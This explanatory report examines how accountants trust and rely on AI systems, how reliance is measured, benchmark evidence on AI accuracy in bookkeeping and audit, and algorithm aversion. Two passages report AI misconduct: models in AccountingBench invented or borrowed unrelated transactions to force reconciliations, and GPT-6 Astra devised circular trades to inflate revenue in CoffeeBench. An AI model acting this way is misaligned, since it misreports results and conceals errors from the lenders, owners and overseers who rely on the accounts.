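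Staff may also comply without trusting. Lehner and colleagues concede that accounting professionals "often have no choice but to trust these systems". But if trust is an attitude, nobody can be forced into it, so it would be more accurate to say that they often have no choice but to rely on the systems. The employee with only an "approve" button is the extreme case. Trust and reliance can also differ when people choose freely. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), a study using interviews and think-aloud sessions, found that students trusted AI less than human experts but relied on it more, because it was available at all hours and let them make mistakes in private. Accountants have different reasons for using a tool, though convenience when working late at month-end is presumably one of them.

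People can also trust a system and overrule it. Suppose an auditor believes a model's figure of $30 million for a client's loan losses but cannot explain how the model produced it. She may settle on $24 million, which she can defend to an inspector. Lehner and colleagues allow for something like this. They say people may trust AI to reach the right conclusion and still fail to carry it out, perhaps because the company has no ethical guidelines for AI or because they refuse to take orders from machines. They call this a lack of organisational trust, as opposed to institutional trust. The distinction threatens to make the claim true by definition, because if every refusal counts as a lack of some kind of trust, no refusal could be evidence against it.

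The step about empty power holds for a system that can only recommend, but not for one that acts directly. If every controller ignored the default rates a system proposed, the system would have no influence on the allowance. By contrast, an agent that blocks a suspicious payment leaves the supplier unpaid until someone with the right permission lifts the block, even if everyone in the department thinks it is absurd.

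A system that only recommends has real authority to the extent that people rely on it. They may do so because they trust it, but also because of workload, policy or convenience. A system that acts needs someone to grant and maintain its permissions. Trust makes both reliance and permission more likely, but neither strictly requires the people who follow the system's recommendations to trust it.

### Whose trust

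People can reasonably trust the same system to different degrees because they see different evidence of how it performs. At the British food distributor, the finance director who delegated the work to the invoice agent sees a monthly report with an error rate of 2%. The bookkeeper sees only the invoices that the agent could not match, so nearly everything that reaches her is a failure or a doubtful case. She may come to distrust a system that deserves the director's trust, or at least underestimate how well it handles the routine invoices she never sees.

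A bank that lends to the distributor sees neither the report nor the queue. It reads the annual accounts and may not know that an agent posted any entries. It mostly trusts the company, the auditor and the rules they work under, and it could lose money through an error that the finance director willingly risked. If the bank lost that trust, it might charge more for the next loan, but this would not stop the agent from posting entries.

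Studies do not always distinguish between these groups. Akin, Wilczkowska and Akin (2026), in *Ethical and Data Privacy Risks in AI-Driven Accounting*, interviewed 24 accountants in and around Bristol and Bath, then surveyed the same 24 on five-point scales. One scale covered "stakeholder trust", but the ratings came from the accountants, and no separate group of lenders or shareholders took part. The study also did not observe what the accountants did when a system gave them a recommendation.

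### Weight of advice

For numerical estimates, researchers usually measure reliance with the weight of advice. A participant makes an estimate, sees the advice and then gives a final figure:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

If an auditor first expects losses of $20 million, sees a recommendation of $30 million and settles on $24 million, she has moved $4 million of a possible $10 million, so her weight of advice is 0.4. It would be 0 if she ignored the advice and 1 if she adopted it completely.

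*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. If a person's estimate and the advisor's are independent and about equally accurate, moving halfway is usually sensible, so people tend to give advice too little weight. But participants were responding to a description of the advisor, which may be wrong.

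The measure does not depend on whether the advice was right. The auditor's score is 0.4 whether actual losses come to $22 million or $35 million. In the first case, her estimate moved from $2 million too low to $2 million too high. In the second, she should have raised it much further.

The formula also gives unreliable results when the advice is close to the initial estimate. An auditor who starts at $29.9 million, sees advice of $30 million and ends at $30.4 million scores 5, and if her first figure had matched the advice, the formula would divide by zero. Researchers therefore drop or trim such cases, and their choices affect the results. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) excluded gaps below five units and limited every ratio to between 0 and 1, which gave average weights of 0.38 for an enterprise AI and 0.41 for a personal one. A pooled regression, in which rounds with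 larger gaps count for more, gave 0.65 and 0.55. The regression's margins of error are wide, so the change in order may be due to chance, but the two methods give very different estimates of how much people relied on the tools.

Averages can also hide what individuals did. A mean of 0.4 could come from ten auditors who each moved 40% of the way to the advice, or from four who adopted it completely and six who ignored it. If the advice was badly wrong, the second group would produce four files containing the whole error. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a meta-analysis of more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues found that compromise was the most common response overall and complete adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised.

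### One hundred recommendations

An invoice code is right or wrong, so reliance on recommended codes needs a different measure. Suppose a bookkeeper reviews 100 recommended codes, of which 90 are right. She accepts 88 of the right ones and 7 of the wrong ones. She has therefore accepted 70% of the wrong recommendations (over-reliance) and rejected about 2% of the right ones (under-reliance). Her overall acceptance rate doesn't show this, because 95% looks reasonable for a system that is right 90% of the time.

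The acceptance rate could not have shown this. Only 90 of the 100 recommendations were right, so anyone who accepted 95 must have accepted at least five of the wrong ones and might have accepted all ten. A 95% acceptance rate could therefore mean over-reliance of anywhere from 50% to 100%.

Even the 70% figure leaves out what the bookkeeper would have done alone. Suppose she had written down her own code for each invoice before seeing the system's:

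| Recommendation | Her first answer | Cases | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 78 | 78 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong in the same way | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Only three of the seven wrong codes she accepted replaced a right answer of her own. She would have got the other four invoices wrong without the system. Her first answers were right 84 times and her final ones 91 times, assuming she kept her own code whenever she rejected the system's. Accepting every code would have given 90 right answers, so her review improved the result by one invoice.

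*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should, and found no agreement on how to count such cases. Ten of the experiments took what the review calls the traditional view, which compares only the system's recommendation with the person's final decision. This method would give the bookkeeper's 70%. Another ten looked at cases in which the person and the system initially disagreed. Measured this way, the bookkeeper switched to the system's answer in 10 of the 12 cases where it was right (83%) and kept her own answer in 3 of the 6 where she was right (50%). The remaining two studied how far the technology dominates the person's judgment, for better or worse.

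Researchers can calculate "over-reliance" from different counts, so anyone comparing rates between studies has to check the denominators. A formula in the review's appendix divides the right answers that people abandoned by all initial disagreements, which gives the bookkeeper 3 out of 18, or 17%, for the same work. The appendix also swaps the numerator and denominator in the formula for weight of advice, which would turn the auditor's 0.4 into 2.5.

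A high rate can also arise in more than one way. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses signal detection theory, developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, to separate a general readiness to accept advice from skill at telling whether it is right. The standard calculation converts the bookkeeper's two acceptance rates, 97.8% for right recommendations and 70% for wrong ones, into scores on a normal curve, about 2.01 and 0.52. The difference, 1.49, measures her skill. A difference of zero would mean she accepted wrong codes as readily as right ones, so she can tell them apart to some extent. The average of the two scores with its sign reversed, about −1.27, measures her readiness to accept, and a negative value means she leans towards accepting.

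If she kept the same skill but had no bias toward accepting or rejecting, she would accept about 77% of the right codes and 23% of the wrong ones. Her over-reliance would fall by two-thirds, but she would needlessly reject about 21 right codes instead of two. That is an improvement only if an accepted error costs more than about four times as much as a needless rejection. Paying a bill twice would easily cost that much, but coding one to the wrong department may not. We therefore can't conclude from a 70% over-reliance rate alone that the bookkeeper should be more suspicious. Training her to recognise wrong codes would help whichever mistake costs more.

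Most of this evidence comes from artificial settings. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and seven used a simulated AI. Twenty of the 22 asked participants for an answer before showing them the advice, whereas accounting software often shows its proposal straight away. The company then doesn't know what the bookkeeper would have chosen without the proposal, so it can calculate her 70% but not her 83% or 50%.

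### Why trust surveys predict behaviour poorly

Asking people how much they trust a system is easier than recording what they do with its output, but it is a poor substitute because the two do not always move together. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that had measured both and found that the average correlation across people was quite low, so more trusting people did not necessarily use automation more. When experimenters made the automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as use.

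Studies differ on how closely trust ratings track reliance. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, people's dependence on automation rose and fell with its reliability, but their trust ratings did not change. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites some work that found a strong link between trust and reliance and some that found that the two diverged. This evidence shows that a trust rating is a poor substitute for a record of decisions, but not that trust has no effect.

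Trust is only one influence on whether people rely on automation. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* also lists workload, risk, the environment and the automation's performance. In Patton's first experiment, a simulated warehouse task, people used the automation more when they had high trust in it and low confidence in themselves. A new bookkeeper and a controller with 20 years' experience might both rate their trust in a system at four out of five, but only the bookkeeper would follow it on a difficult lease.

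Trust ratings are also usually more general than decisions. A survey question covers the whole system, while the decision concerns one invoice from a supplier the bookkeeper may know well. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that a general tendency to trust had not predicted reliance in earlier work. It instead compares the trust people report after one problem with whether they switch to the AI's answer on the next problem where they disagree with it. Where company policy requires everyone to use a system, reliance hardly varies between people, so differences in trust can predict little.

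### Relying on an estimate with no known answer

Measuring over-reliance requires a right answer to compare against, and a bank's loan-loss allowance has none on the reporting date. Later events only partly show whether the estimate was sound. If the bank assumed that 2% of borrowers would default and 3% did, the assumption may have been poor, or the economy may have done worse than anyone could reasonably have expected. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mostly tested such measures on tasks with a fixed right answer.

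Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose judging a language model's recommendation by the range of conditions under which the model still gives it. Suppose a controller asks a model whether to assume a 2% or a 3% default rate for loans to shops, and it recommends 3%. She repeats the question several times, then rewords it and reverses the order of the options. If the answer changes, the recommendation has no warrant, meaning no demonstrated basis for relying on it. If the answer stays the same, she asks about narrower cases. If the model switches to 2% for shops that own their premises, the warrant is conditional, and she knows to find out how many of her borrowers own theirs. A recommendation that stays the same in the narrower cases but changes for a related group, such as restaurants, has basic warrant, and one that also stays the same for related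 groups has strong warrant.

Vardi and Sedoc tried this on seven models with 100 everyday and professional questions that had no readily checkable answer. The number of recommendations without warrant ranged from 25 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 81 for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. People who answered the same questions independently tended to agree with one another more when the warrant was stronger, clearly so for six of the models. A model's stated confidence was a less dependable guide. Two models reported 100% confidence in a recommendation about concert venues that changed when the researchers asked again.

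The method tests stability, but a stable answer can be wrong. Vardi and Sedoc point out that a "stubborn" model could have strong warrant for every recommendation it makes. Agreement among people doesn't prove an answer right either, since a whole industry can share a mistaken view of default rates. The tests also cover choices between two options, whereas an allowance can take any value. They are probably most useful to an accountant when they show that a recommendation changes with the order of the options, because such a recommendation gives her no reason to choose one option over the other.

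For positive support, the controller needs evidence from outside the model, such as the independent estimate that auditors already use. Suppose the bank's own data and a separate calculation support an allowance of between $1.5 million and $2 million. Accepting a recommendation of $1.6 million is then justified even if losses later reach $2.6 million, whereas accepting $0.9 million without an explanation is unjustified even if losses turn out to be $0.9 million. Over-reliance on an estimate would mean accepting a figure outside the range that the evidence supported at the time. The weakness of this approach is that the range may be wide. If it also included $2.4 million, the controller could not tell from the evidence which figure to accept.

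How much support a figure needs depends on what happens if it is wrong. Vardi and Sedoc suggest that the same degree of warrant may justify acting on a low-stakes, reversible decision but call for more checking on one that is high-stakes or hard to undo. An estimated electricity bill that the company will correct next month needs less support than an allowance in published accounts. People do not necessarily adjust their reliance on advice to match the stakes. In Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis, when the advisor's description gave no hint of quality, participants gave advice more weight on subjective and uncertain estimates than on questions with one correct answer.

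## How reliable AI systems are at accounting work

In 2026 the best models outscore qualified accountants on short bookkeeping tasks with complete instructions, but on longer tasks they rarely get every part of the answer right. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. Companies that sell accounting software or AI services produced many of these benchmarks.

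### Short tasks with complete instructions

Models do best at coding and posting transactions. *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026) reports a test by DualEntry, which sells accounting software. In August 2026, Grok 4.5 came first of 42 models with 84.2%, and GLM-5.2 and Claude Fable 5 each scored 83.2%. The categories DualEntry lists total only 101 questions, so Grok's lead was one question. In the April round, according to ERP News, models scored above 90% on classifying transactions and writing journal entries, and much lower on the month-end close. Each category has only 12 or 13 questions, so one more wrong answer lowers its score by about eight points, and only large differences between tasks mean much.

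One encouraging result on tax comes from a software maker's single trial. In *GLM 5.2 is (nearly) as accurate as a human book-keeper*, Kurkiewicz (2026) describes giving GLM 5.2 a quarter's transactions from his own company in July 2026 and having it prepare the value-added tax (VAT) return. The model entered 59 transactions in 68 minutes, and its net tax figure was within 7 pence of the one on the return that people had prepared. But people had already found the invoices and written notes on anything the documents didn't explain. A net figure can also hide errors that cancel out, such as £20 too much reclaimed on one purchase and £20 too little on another.

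*Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports the most direct comparison between AI models and people. Mercor, a company that hires experts to write and grade tasks for AI models, gave four simplified month-end tasks to 12 licensed accountants with about five and a half years' experience on average. The tasks required searching a company's files for the right numbers, doing the calculations and delivering a table. The accountants averaged about 37%, and most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. GPT-5, an older model, scored about 69%.

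These conditions suited software better than people. The task writers had originally set out to defeat AI models, using details that were easy to miss and built on one another, so one overlooked number could ruin a score. They had expected junior accountants to average 30%. The accountants also had no colleagues to ask and no prior knowledge of the company. Even so, a controller is probably wrong to assume that a junior would do this kind of work more accurately than a current model.

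### A complete month-end task

The full-length tasks are much harder for the models. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes 160 of them, set in ten fictional companies whose books stop at a month-end. The model receives a short request with no list of files and must find and read seven or eight files on average. Experts divided each correct answer into about 14 separate points, each of which a response either meets or misses.

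In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 met 56.4% of these points, the highest share of nine models, but it fully solved only 20.1% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts. The most consistent model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fully solved only 2.6% of the tasks in all eight attempts. For 93 of the 160 tasks, no model produced a full solution in any attempt. A partly right answer may still save time for an accountant who intends to finish the work herself. Consistency matters most when an agent posts its own entries, because the company gets one attempt and doesn't know whether it is a good one.

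Mercor selected tasks on which three leading models had done badly, which lowers the scores. Newer models have done somewhat better. In autumn 2026, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 61.8% and GPT-6 Astra at 57.9%. By late November, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* listed a top score of 71.5%, but it used 100 tasks instead of 160, which may explain some of the rise. The best models still fully completed only a small share of the tasks on the first try.

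Benchek and colleagues classified 74 failures by the three leading models in the July test. None came from misusing a tool, and 59% to 79% of each model's failures were reasoning errors. Fable 5, for example, treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted.

In a sample task, Muse Spark 1.1 had to check the costs that a law firm had paid on its clients' behalf. It confirmed that two records showed the same zero balance and corrected $2,950 in mislabeled entries. But it missed $23,500 in contract lawyers' fees that the firm had wrongly recorded as an expense instead of an asset. The model took the zero balance as evidence that nothing needed correcting, although the balance would also be zero if the costs had gone to the wrong account. It had not opened the document that showed how to treat the fees.

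*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can turn invoices, contracts and bank statements into journal entries and then into a balance sheet. The best of six older models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, produced an exactly correct balance sheet 46% of the time. Many of the errors were in arithmetic. DeepSeek Chat's balance sheets were correct in 6.7% of cases, but would have been correct in 47.3% if an ordinary program had totalled the model's entries. A company can largely avoid these errors by letting its accounting software do the arithmetic.

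Wrong citations are harder to fix. Among Gemini 3 Flash's entries with the right accounts and amounts, 52% cited the wrong documents, and prompting the model to cite more carefully barely helped. A controller who follows such a citation finds paperwork that doesn't support the entry and has to search for the right document herself.

Real office files are no easier for AI systems. *Finch* drew 172 spreadsheet workflows from companies' emails and file histories. GPT 5.1 Pro, a model from late 2025, passed 38.4% of them.

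### Twelve closes in a row

In July 2025, Penrose, a New York company that sells accounting software, tested AI models with AccountingBench. The models had to close the books of a real software company for each month of a year, and Penrose compared their balances with a human accountant's. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* reports that the strongest models were typically within 1% of the accountant's figures after the first month. Their results then worsened as mistakes accumulated in the ledger, because each monthly close starts from the balances of the last.

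When the ledger and the bank statement disagreed, some models made the problem worse by inventing a transaction or using an unrelated one to fill the gap. The accounts then reconciled, but the second false entry made the original mistake harder to find. Reconciliation shows only that two totals agree, which is good evidence of accuracy as long as the preparer has not forced them to match.

This result is old and comes from one company's books, and every model tested is now far behind the best. But later benchmarks don't show that the problem has gone away. Each task in *APEX-Accounting* starts with prepared books at a single month-end, so a model never has to work with its own earlier mistakes. A model could improve greatly on that test and still produce poor December accounts after eleven months of small errors.

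*CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulation by Sakana AI and KPMG's Japanese firm AZSA, suggests that pressure to meet performance targets still matters. Six AI agents ran a coffee supply chain for 90 simulated days. Under that pressure, GPT-6 Astra devised circular trades, in which companies sell goods to one another and back again to inflate revenue or profit. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to take part. The agents were running businesses, not keeping their books. Still, GPT-6 Astra was one of the two most profitable models in the simulation, so its skill did not guarantee integrity, which Mayer, Davis and Schoorman treat as a separate basis for trust.

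### Analysis, audit and estimates

The newest models score similarly on financial analysis. As of 19 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 69.47% on Vals AI's *Finance Agent*, a test of research tasks for financial analysts, while Gemini 4 Neon had scored 68.56% and Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 67.85%. These tasks involve studying companies rather than preparing their accounts, so the scores are weak evidence of whether the models post entries correctly. The research group Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on a broader set of tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the group's standard for an employee.

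Evidence on external audit is much weaker. The benchmark in *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting* (Kern, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) leaves out audit, tax, consolidation (combining the accounts of several companies) and foreign currencies. It also doesn't test whether a model asks questions when instructions are unclear, which is a large part of what auditors do.

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026) searched 1,406 pages of three banks' annual reports for the sources of 18 figures. A standard keyword search ranked the right page first for 13 figures and in the top three for all 18. For an audit test, the auditor would still have to confirm that the number on the page covers the right item, year and unit, which the paper treats as a separate task.

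Benchmarks also provide little evidence of how well AI systems handle complex estimates. Mercor's quality checks were meant to ensure that each task had a single defensible answer, which rules out estimates such as a bank's loan-loss allowance. Huang and colleagues separate two parts of that work. Someone can check the calculation of an allowance from approved default rates by redoing it. Deciding whether the forecast behind those rates is believable requires weighing evidence, and competent people may disagree. Even perfect accuracy in the calculation gives the bank little reason to trust a model's judgment of the forecast.

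### Accountants using AI at work

Benchmarks mostly test models working alone, but Choi and Xie (2025), in *Human + AI in Accounting*, studied accountants who use AI in their jobs. They surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms that used one company's accounting software. The survey was not a cross-section of the profession. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), a blog post, points out that nine respondents worked for a firm that partnered with Choi and Xie, and nearly all the others used that firm's software.

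Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week and moved about 8.5% of their time (nearly three and a half hours in a 40-hour week) from data entry to work such as talking to clients and checking quality. AI use was also associated with a monthly close that was 7.5 days shorter and a general ledger with 12% more detail. A more detailed ledger might, for example, list flights and hotels separately instead of putting both under travel.

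Choi and Xie treat the faster close and the more detailed ledger as signs of better reporting. Both are useful to a manager, but neither shows how many entries are wrong. A system could divide travel expenses into five accounts and still put many of the bills in the wrong one.

The software showed a confidence score with each classification it proposed. PYMNTS's *Does Gen AI in Accounting Live up to the Hype?* reports that experienced accountants stepped in more often when the score was low, while less experienced ones sometimes accepted the output anyway. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, junior staff gained less from the software as a result. Choi and Xie, quoted in CFO Dive, say inexperienced accountants may also make too little use of the AI's suggestions. Confidence scores apparently help most when the accountant can already recognize a doubtful entry.

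It is less certain that the AI caused the gains, because the firms chose to adopt it. A growing firm with tidy records and a new controller might be more likely to buy the software, and might have closed its books sooner even without it. Comparing a firm with its own past removes the effect of constant differences between firms, but not the effect of a controller who arrived in the same month as the software. Comparing seniors with juniors has a similar weakness, because they may handle different clients and face different time pressure.

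Choi and Xie acknowledge the first problem when they describe their plan for a follow-up experiment. They intended to recruit about 300 accountants and compare how those with and without AI assistance did the same tasks. That would give much better evidence of cause, although experimental tasks can't reproduce a year of work with the same clients.

### Why an average score is a poor guide to delegation

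Suppose a monthly close has 20 steps and an AI system has a 1% chance of making an error on each. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, about 18% of closes will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^20), and the chance that all 12 closes in a year are correct is about 9%. With a 5% error rate per step, about 64% of closes will contain an error.

Suppose instead that the errors cluster, so that a fault ruins all 20 steps in one of every 100 closes and the system makes no other mistakes. The error rate per step is still 1%, but only 1% of closes contain an error, and each of those fails completely. The two systems have the same average accuracy but need quite different precautions.

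The results from *APEX-Accounting* suggest that real errors bunch together. If Fable 5 had a 56.4% chance of meeting each point, independently of the others, it would have got everything right on a task with the median ten points about once in 300 attempts. Given eight attempts at each, it would have solved only about 3% of such tasks, but it solved 20.1% of the whole benchmark. Part of the gap arises because some tasks have fewer points, but most likely Fable 5 also did some tasks well throughout and went badly wrong on others.

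Different models can also make the same mistake. On a task about a new tenant, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both reported the floor area of the new lease as the total for the whole company. A company that used one model to check the other would have seen both give the same wrong number.

One wrong posting may cause errors in many reports. Suppose a company pays $12,000 on 1 January for a year's insurance, and its system records the whole amount as a January expense instead of recording $1,000 each month. January's profit is then $11,000 too low, and profit in each of the next 11 months is $1,000 too high. The annual total is correct, but a lender that checks the company's monthly profit could reach a wrong conclusion in any of the 12 months.

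An average accuracy rate also gives every item the same weight. A company might have 990 routine bills of $500 and ten unusual transactions of $200,000, such as legal settlements or loans to directors. A system that got every bill right and every unusual transaction wrong would be 99% accurate by number of items but would mishandle about 80% of the money. The company also has the fewest past examples of rare items to test the system on, so the 99% may come almost entirely from easy cases.

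An AI system that was accurate at a task may become less accurate when the vendor updates it, because a new model can have a higher average score and still fail at something the old one did well. Fable 5 scored almost four points more than Muse Spark 1.1 on *APEX-Accounting*, but Muse Spark 1.1 fully solved 18 tasks at least once that Fable 5 never fully solved. A company that switched to Fable 5 for its higher average could get worse results on the task it cared about.

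Changes to the surrounding software carry the same risk. Tumpati and colleagues used a program to show models where their balance sheets disagreed with their own entries. This feedback raised the share of exactly correct balance sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points across three model families. But smaller models became 13 to 52 points worse at identifying contradictions among the source documents, a decline that a finance department would have missed if it tracked only the balance sheets.

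### Confidence scores

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the system is right, so that about 95 of every 100 entries scored at 95% confidence are correct. Three hypothetical systems show why calibration matters and why it isn't enough. Each codes 1,000 invoices and gets 900 right.

| System | Confidence shown | Errors implied by the scores | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
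| A | 90% on all 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 99% on 800 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 54% on the other 200 | 92 | 92 |
| C | 99% on all 1,000 | 10 | 100 |

System C is overconfident, and a company that believed its scores would expect only a tenth of the errors that C made. System A is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a bookkeeper decide which invoices to check first. System B's scores are far more useful, because a bookkeeper who checks only the 200 doubtful invoices will see 92 of the 100 errors.

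A standard measure, the Brier score, captures both qualities. It is the average, over all the invoices, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better. A wrong answer at 99% confidence adds about 0.98 to the total before averaging, compared with about 0.29 for a wrong answer at 54%. B scores about 0.058, A 0.090 and C 0.098.

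Calibration is harder to judge for language models because they produce text by estimating which word, or part of a word, is likely to come next. Huang and colleagues warn that this likelihood is not the probability that an accounting conclusion is correct. A model may assign a high probability to the next words in a sentence about a lease even when the resulting statement is false.

Some vendors now sell models built to return probabilities. *Drex Max Named the Leading Decision Model* (2026), a press release from Nace.AI, describes one that reads an invoice, its purchase order and the company's approval rules. The model gives separate probabilities that the invoice is ready for approval, lacks evidence or breaks a policy. According to the release, it ranked first among such models on an independent index that penalises confident errors. The ranking is some evidence that the model is well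 calibrated in general, but the index doesn't test it on any particular company's suppliers.

A system may also be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated on one kind of entry. Suppose it gives a 95% confidence score to each of 1,000 entries, of which 950 are invoices and 50 are leases. If 20 invoices and 30 leases are wrong, the total of 50 errors matches the expected 5%, but the system was right on about 98% of the invoices and only 40% of the leases. A company needs to compare the scores with actual results for each kind of entry before using them to decide what to post automatically, and again after an update.

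## When accountants and auditors reject sound machine recommendations

Even a well-calibrated AI system cannot improve the accounts if people give its recommendations too little weight. This under-reliance has many causes, including a general reluctance to take advice from anybody. Algorithm aversion is the narrower tendency to give advice from a machine less weight than the same advice from a person. Researchers test for it by giving two groups identical advice and changing only the supposed source.

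### Aversion and appreciation

Psychologists have found biases both against and in favour of machines. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperformed the human alternative. In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore reported that people making numerical estimates preferred advice from an algorithm, a pattern they called algorithm appreciation. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (2026) describes the two findings as complementary.

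Both findings can hold because the participants were in different positions. Those in the 2015 work had watched the algorithm fail, while people who haven't seen an algorithm fail can trust it because they believe computers are generally accurate. The measures can also differ, since some require people to choose between an algorithm's forecast and their own, while others let them move their estimate part of the way towards the advice. A controller who moves 60% of the way towards an algorithm's figure and only 40% towards a colleague's shows appreciation, but she might still choose her own figure if she had to use one outright.

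Whether people accept AI recommendations also depends on the task. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, pooled 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. People favoured AI by an average of 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it was more capable than a human and saw no need to tailor the decision to the individual case. Otherwise, they favoured humans by an average of 0.50 standard deviations. Coding an invoice probably meets both conditions, but estimating a loan-loss allowance may not, since bankers often say their loans are different from other banks' loans.

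A second meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), found a small average aversion among consumers (0.21 standard deviations) and argues that it changes quickly and often reflects how researchers study it. Only about 15% of the results it pooled measured behaviour. Neither meta-analysis can replace evidence on accountants, who have to defend their figures to other people. According to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), aversion is often stronger among experts in the relevant field.

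### The experiment on a bank's allowance

Most later accounting studies build on an experiment by Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Man Versus Machine*. The figures below come from the 2019 working paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*. In the experiment, 170 audit seniors from the Big Four firms, with four years' experience on average, each played the auditor in charge at a fictional bank, Heartland National.

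The audit firm's own grading of the bank's loans suggested that the allowance was too low and earnings were $28 million too high. The two sides disagreed about the value of the collateral, the property that borrowers had pledged. Prices were rising quickly, so both sides agreed that old appraisals needed updating. The audit firm consulted three property price indices, but the bank had used only the two most aggressive ones. Higher collateral values reduce the allowance and raise profit. The bank's managers said they were confident in their method and preferred not to make any adjustment.

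Audit seniors received identical reports of contrary evidence. Some read that the evidence came from the firm's in-house valuation specialists, and others that it came from Amadeus, the firm's own AI system. Both groups read that the source was reasonably accurate and an approved source of audit evidence.

The researchers also varied how the bank had updated its collateral values. In the more structured version, it applied detailed monthly market data to every property in the same way. In the less structured version, loan officers and credit analysts used their judgment, drawing on comparable sales, local trends and talks with brokers. (The published article describes this contrast as relatively objective against subjective inputs.) Each senior then proposed an adjustment. The averages, in millions of dollars, were:

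| The bank's process | Evidence from human specialists | Evidence from the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Less structured | 22.13 | 19.94 |
| More structured | 19.81 | 11.20 |

The source of the evidence made little difference when the bank's process looked like guesswork. When the process looked systematic, seniors proposed correcting 40% of the disputed amount if the evidence came from the AI system and 71% if it came from the specialists. On average, seniors with the AI system's evidence would have left $8.6 million more of the disputed profit in the accounts.

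The structured process did not deserve this extra respect because, according to the working paper, the bank's managers could change the collateral value of every loan by swapping one index for another. Seniors rated the bank's evidence more highly when the process was structured, whoever had supplied the contrary evidence. But the higher rating led to significantly smaller adjustments only when the contrary evidence came from the AI system. Aversion apparently affected how seniors weighed the bank's evidence against the contrary evidence, and had little effect on how they judged the bank's evidence alone.

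The key statistic is the interaction, which tests whether structure mattered more for the AI system's evidence than for the specialists'. Its p-value, the probability of a pattern at least this strong arising by chance, was 0.02. That was from a one-tailed test, which counts only results in the predicted direction. The usual two-tailed test would give just under 0.05. Both figures exclude 29 of the 199 respondents, whom the researchers dropped for misremembering the source or the bank's method. With everyone included, the one-tailed p-value was 0.16, which is too high to support the claim.

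Dropping inattentive people, a common practice, removed 12 of 47 seniors from the group with the structured process and the AI system, but only 3 of 50 from the group with the unstructured process and the specialists. Random assignment makes groups comparable only if they stay intact, and the group that lost the most people produced the main result. The difference between 11.20 and 19.81 is large and statistically strong among the 170 who remained, but the claim that aversion appears mainly against structured client evidence is much less secure.

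### Explanations and accuracy rates

Some later experiments looked for conditions that reduce the discount. Outside accounting, *Interaction Context is Key* (2025) pooled 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion and found that they helped modestly, with an overall effect of 0.23.

One obvious way to try to reduce these rejections is to explain the recommendation more fully. *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) tested this with 98 audit managers. A fictional car and property insurer had set aside $560 million for claims, while the audit firm's specialist (human or AI) calculated $588 million. They disagreed because the insurer expected travel after the pandemic to stay 16% below its old level, while the specialist expected it to stay only 10% below, and more driving means more accidents. Every manager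 received a memo from the specialist, and some memos included an extra section on the factors behind the forecast.

With the short memo, managers proposed average adjustments of $19.20 million for the human specialist and $12.76 million for the AI system. With the long memo, they proposed $15.74 million for the specialist and $16.66 million for the AI system. The extra detail closed the gap, raising the average for the AI system by $3.9 million and lowering the average for the specialist by $3.5 million. Neither change was statistically significant on its own, and the interaction between memo length and type of adviser would not be significant at the usual 5% level in a two-tailed test.

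Suppose the pattern is real and the long memo led managers to think harder, so that about $16 million is what they would propose after proper thought. Then the short memo made them trust the AI system too little and the human too much, by roughly equal amounts. Commerford and Holman had predicted the excess trust in the human, because people tend to accept an expert's conclusion without examining it. Much of this research implicitly treats the weight people give to human advice as correct, and may therefore exaggerate their aversion to machine advice.

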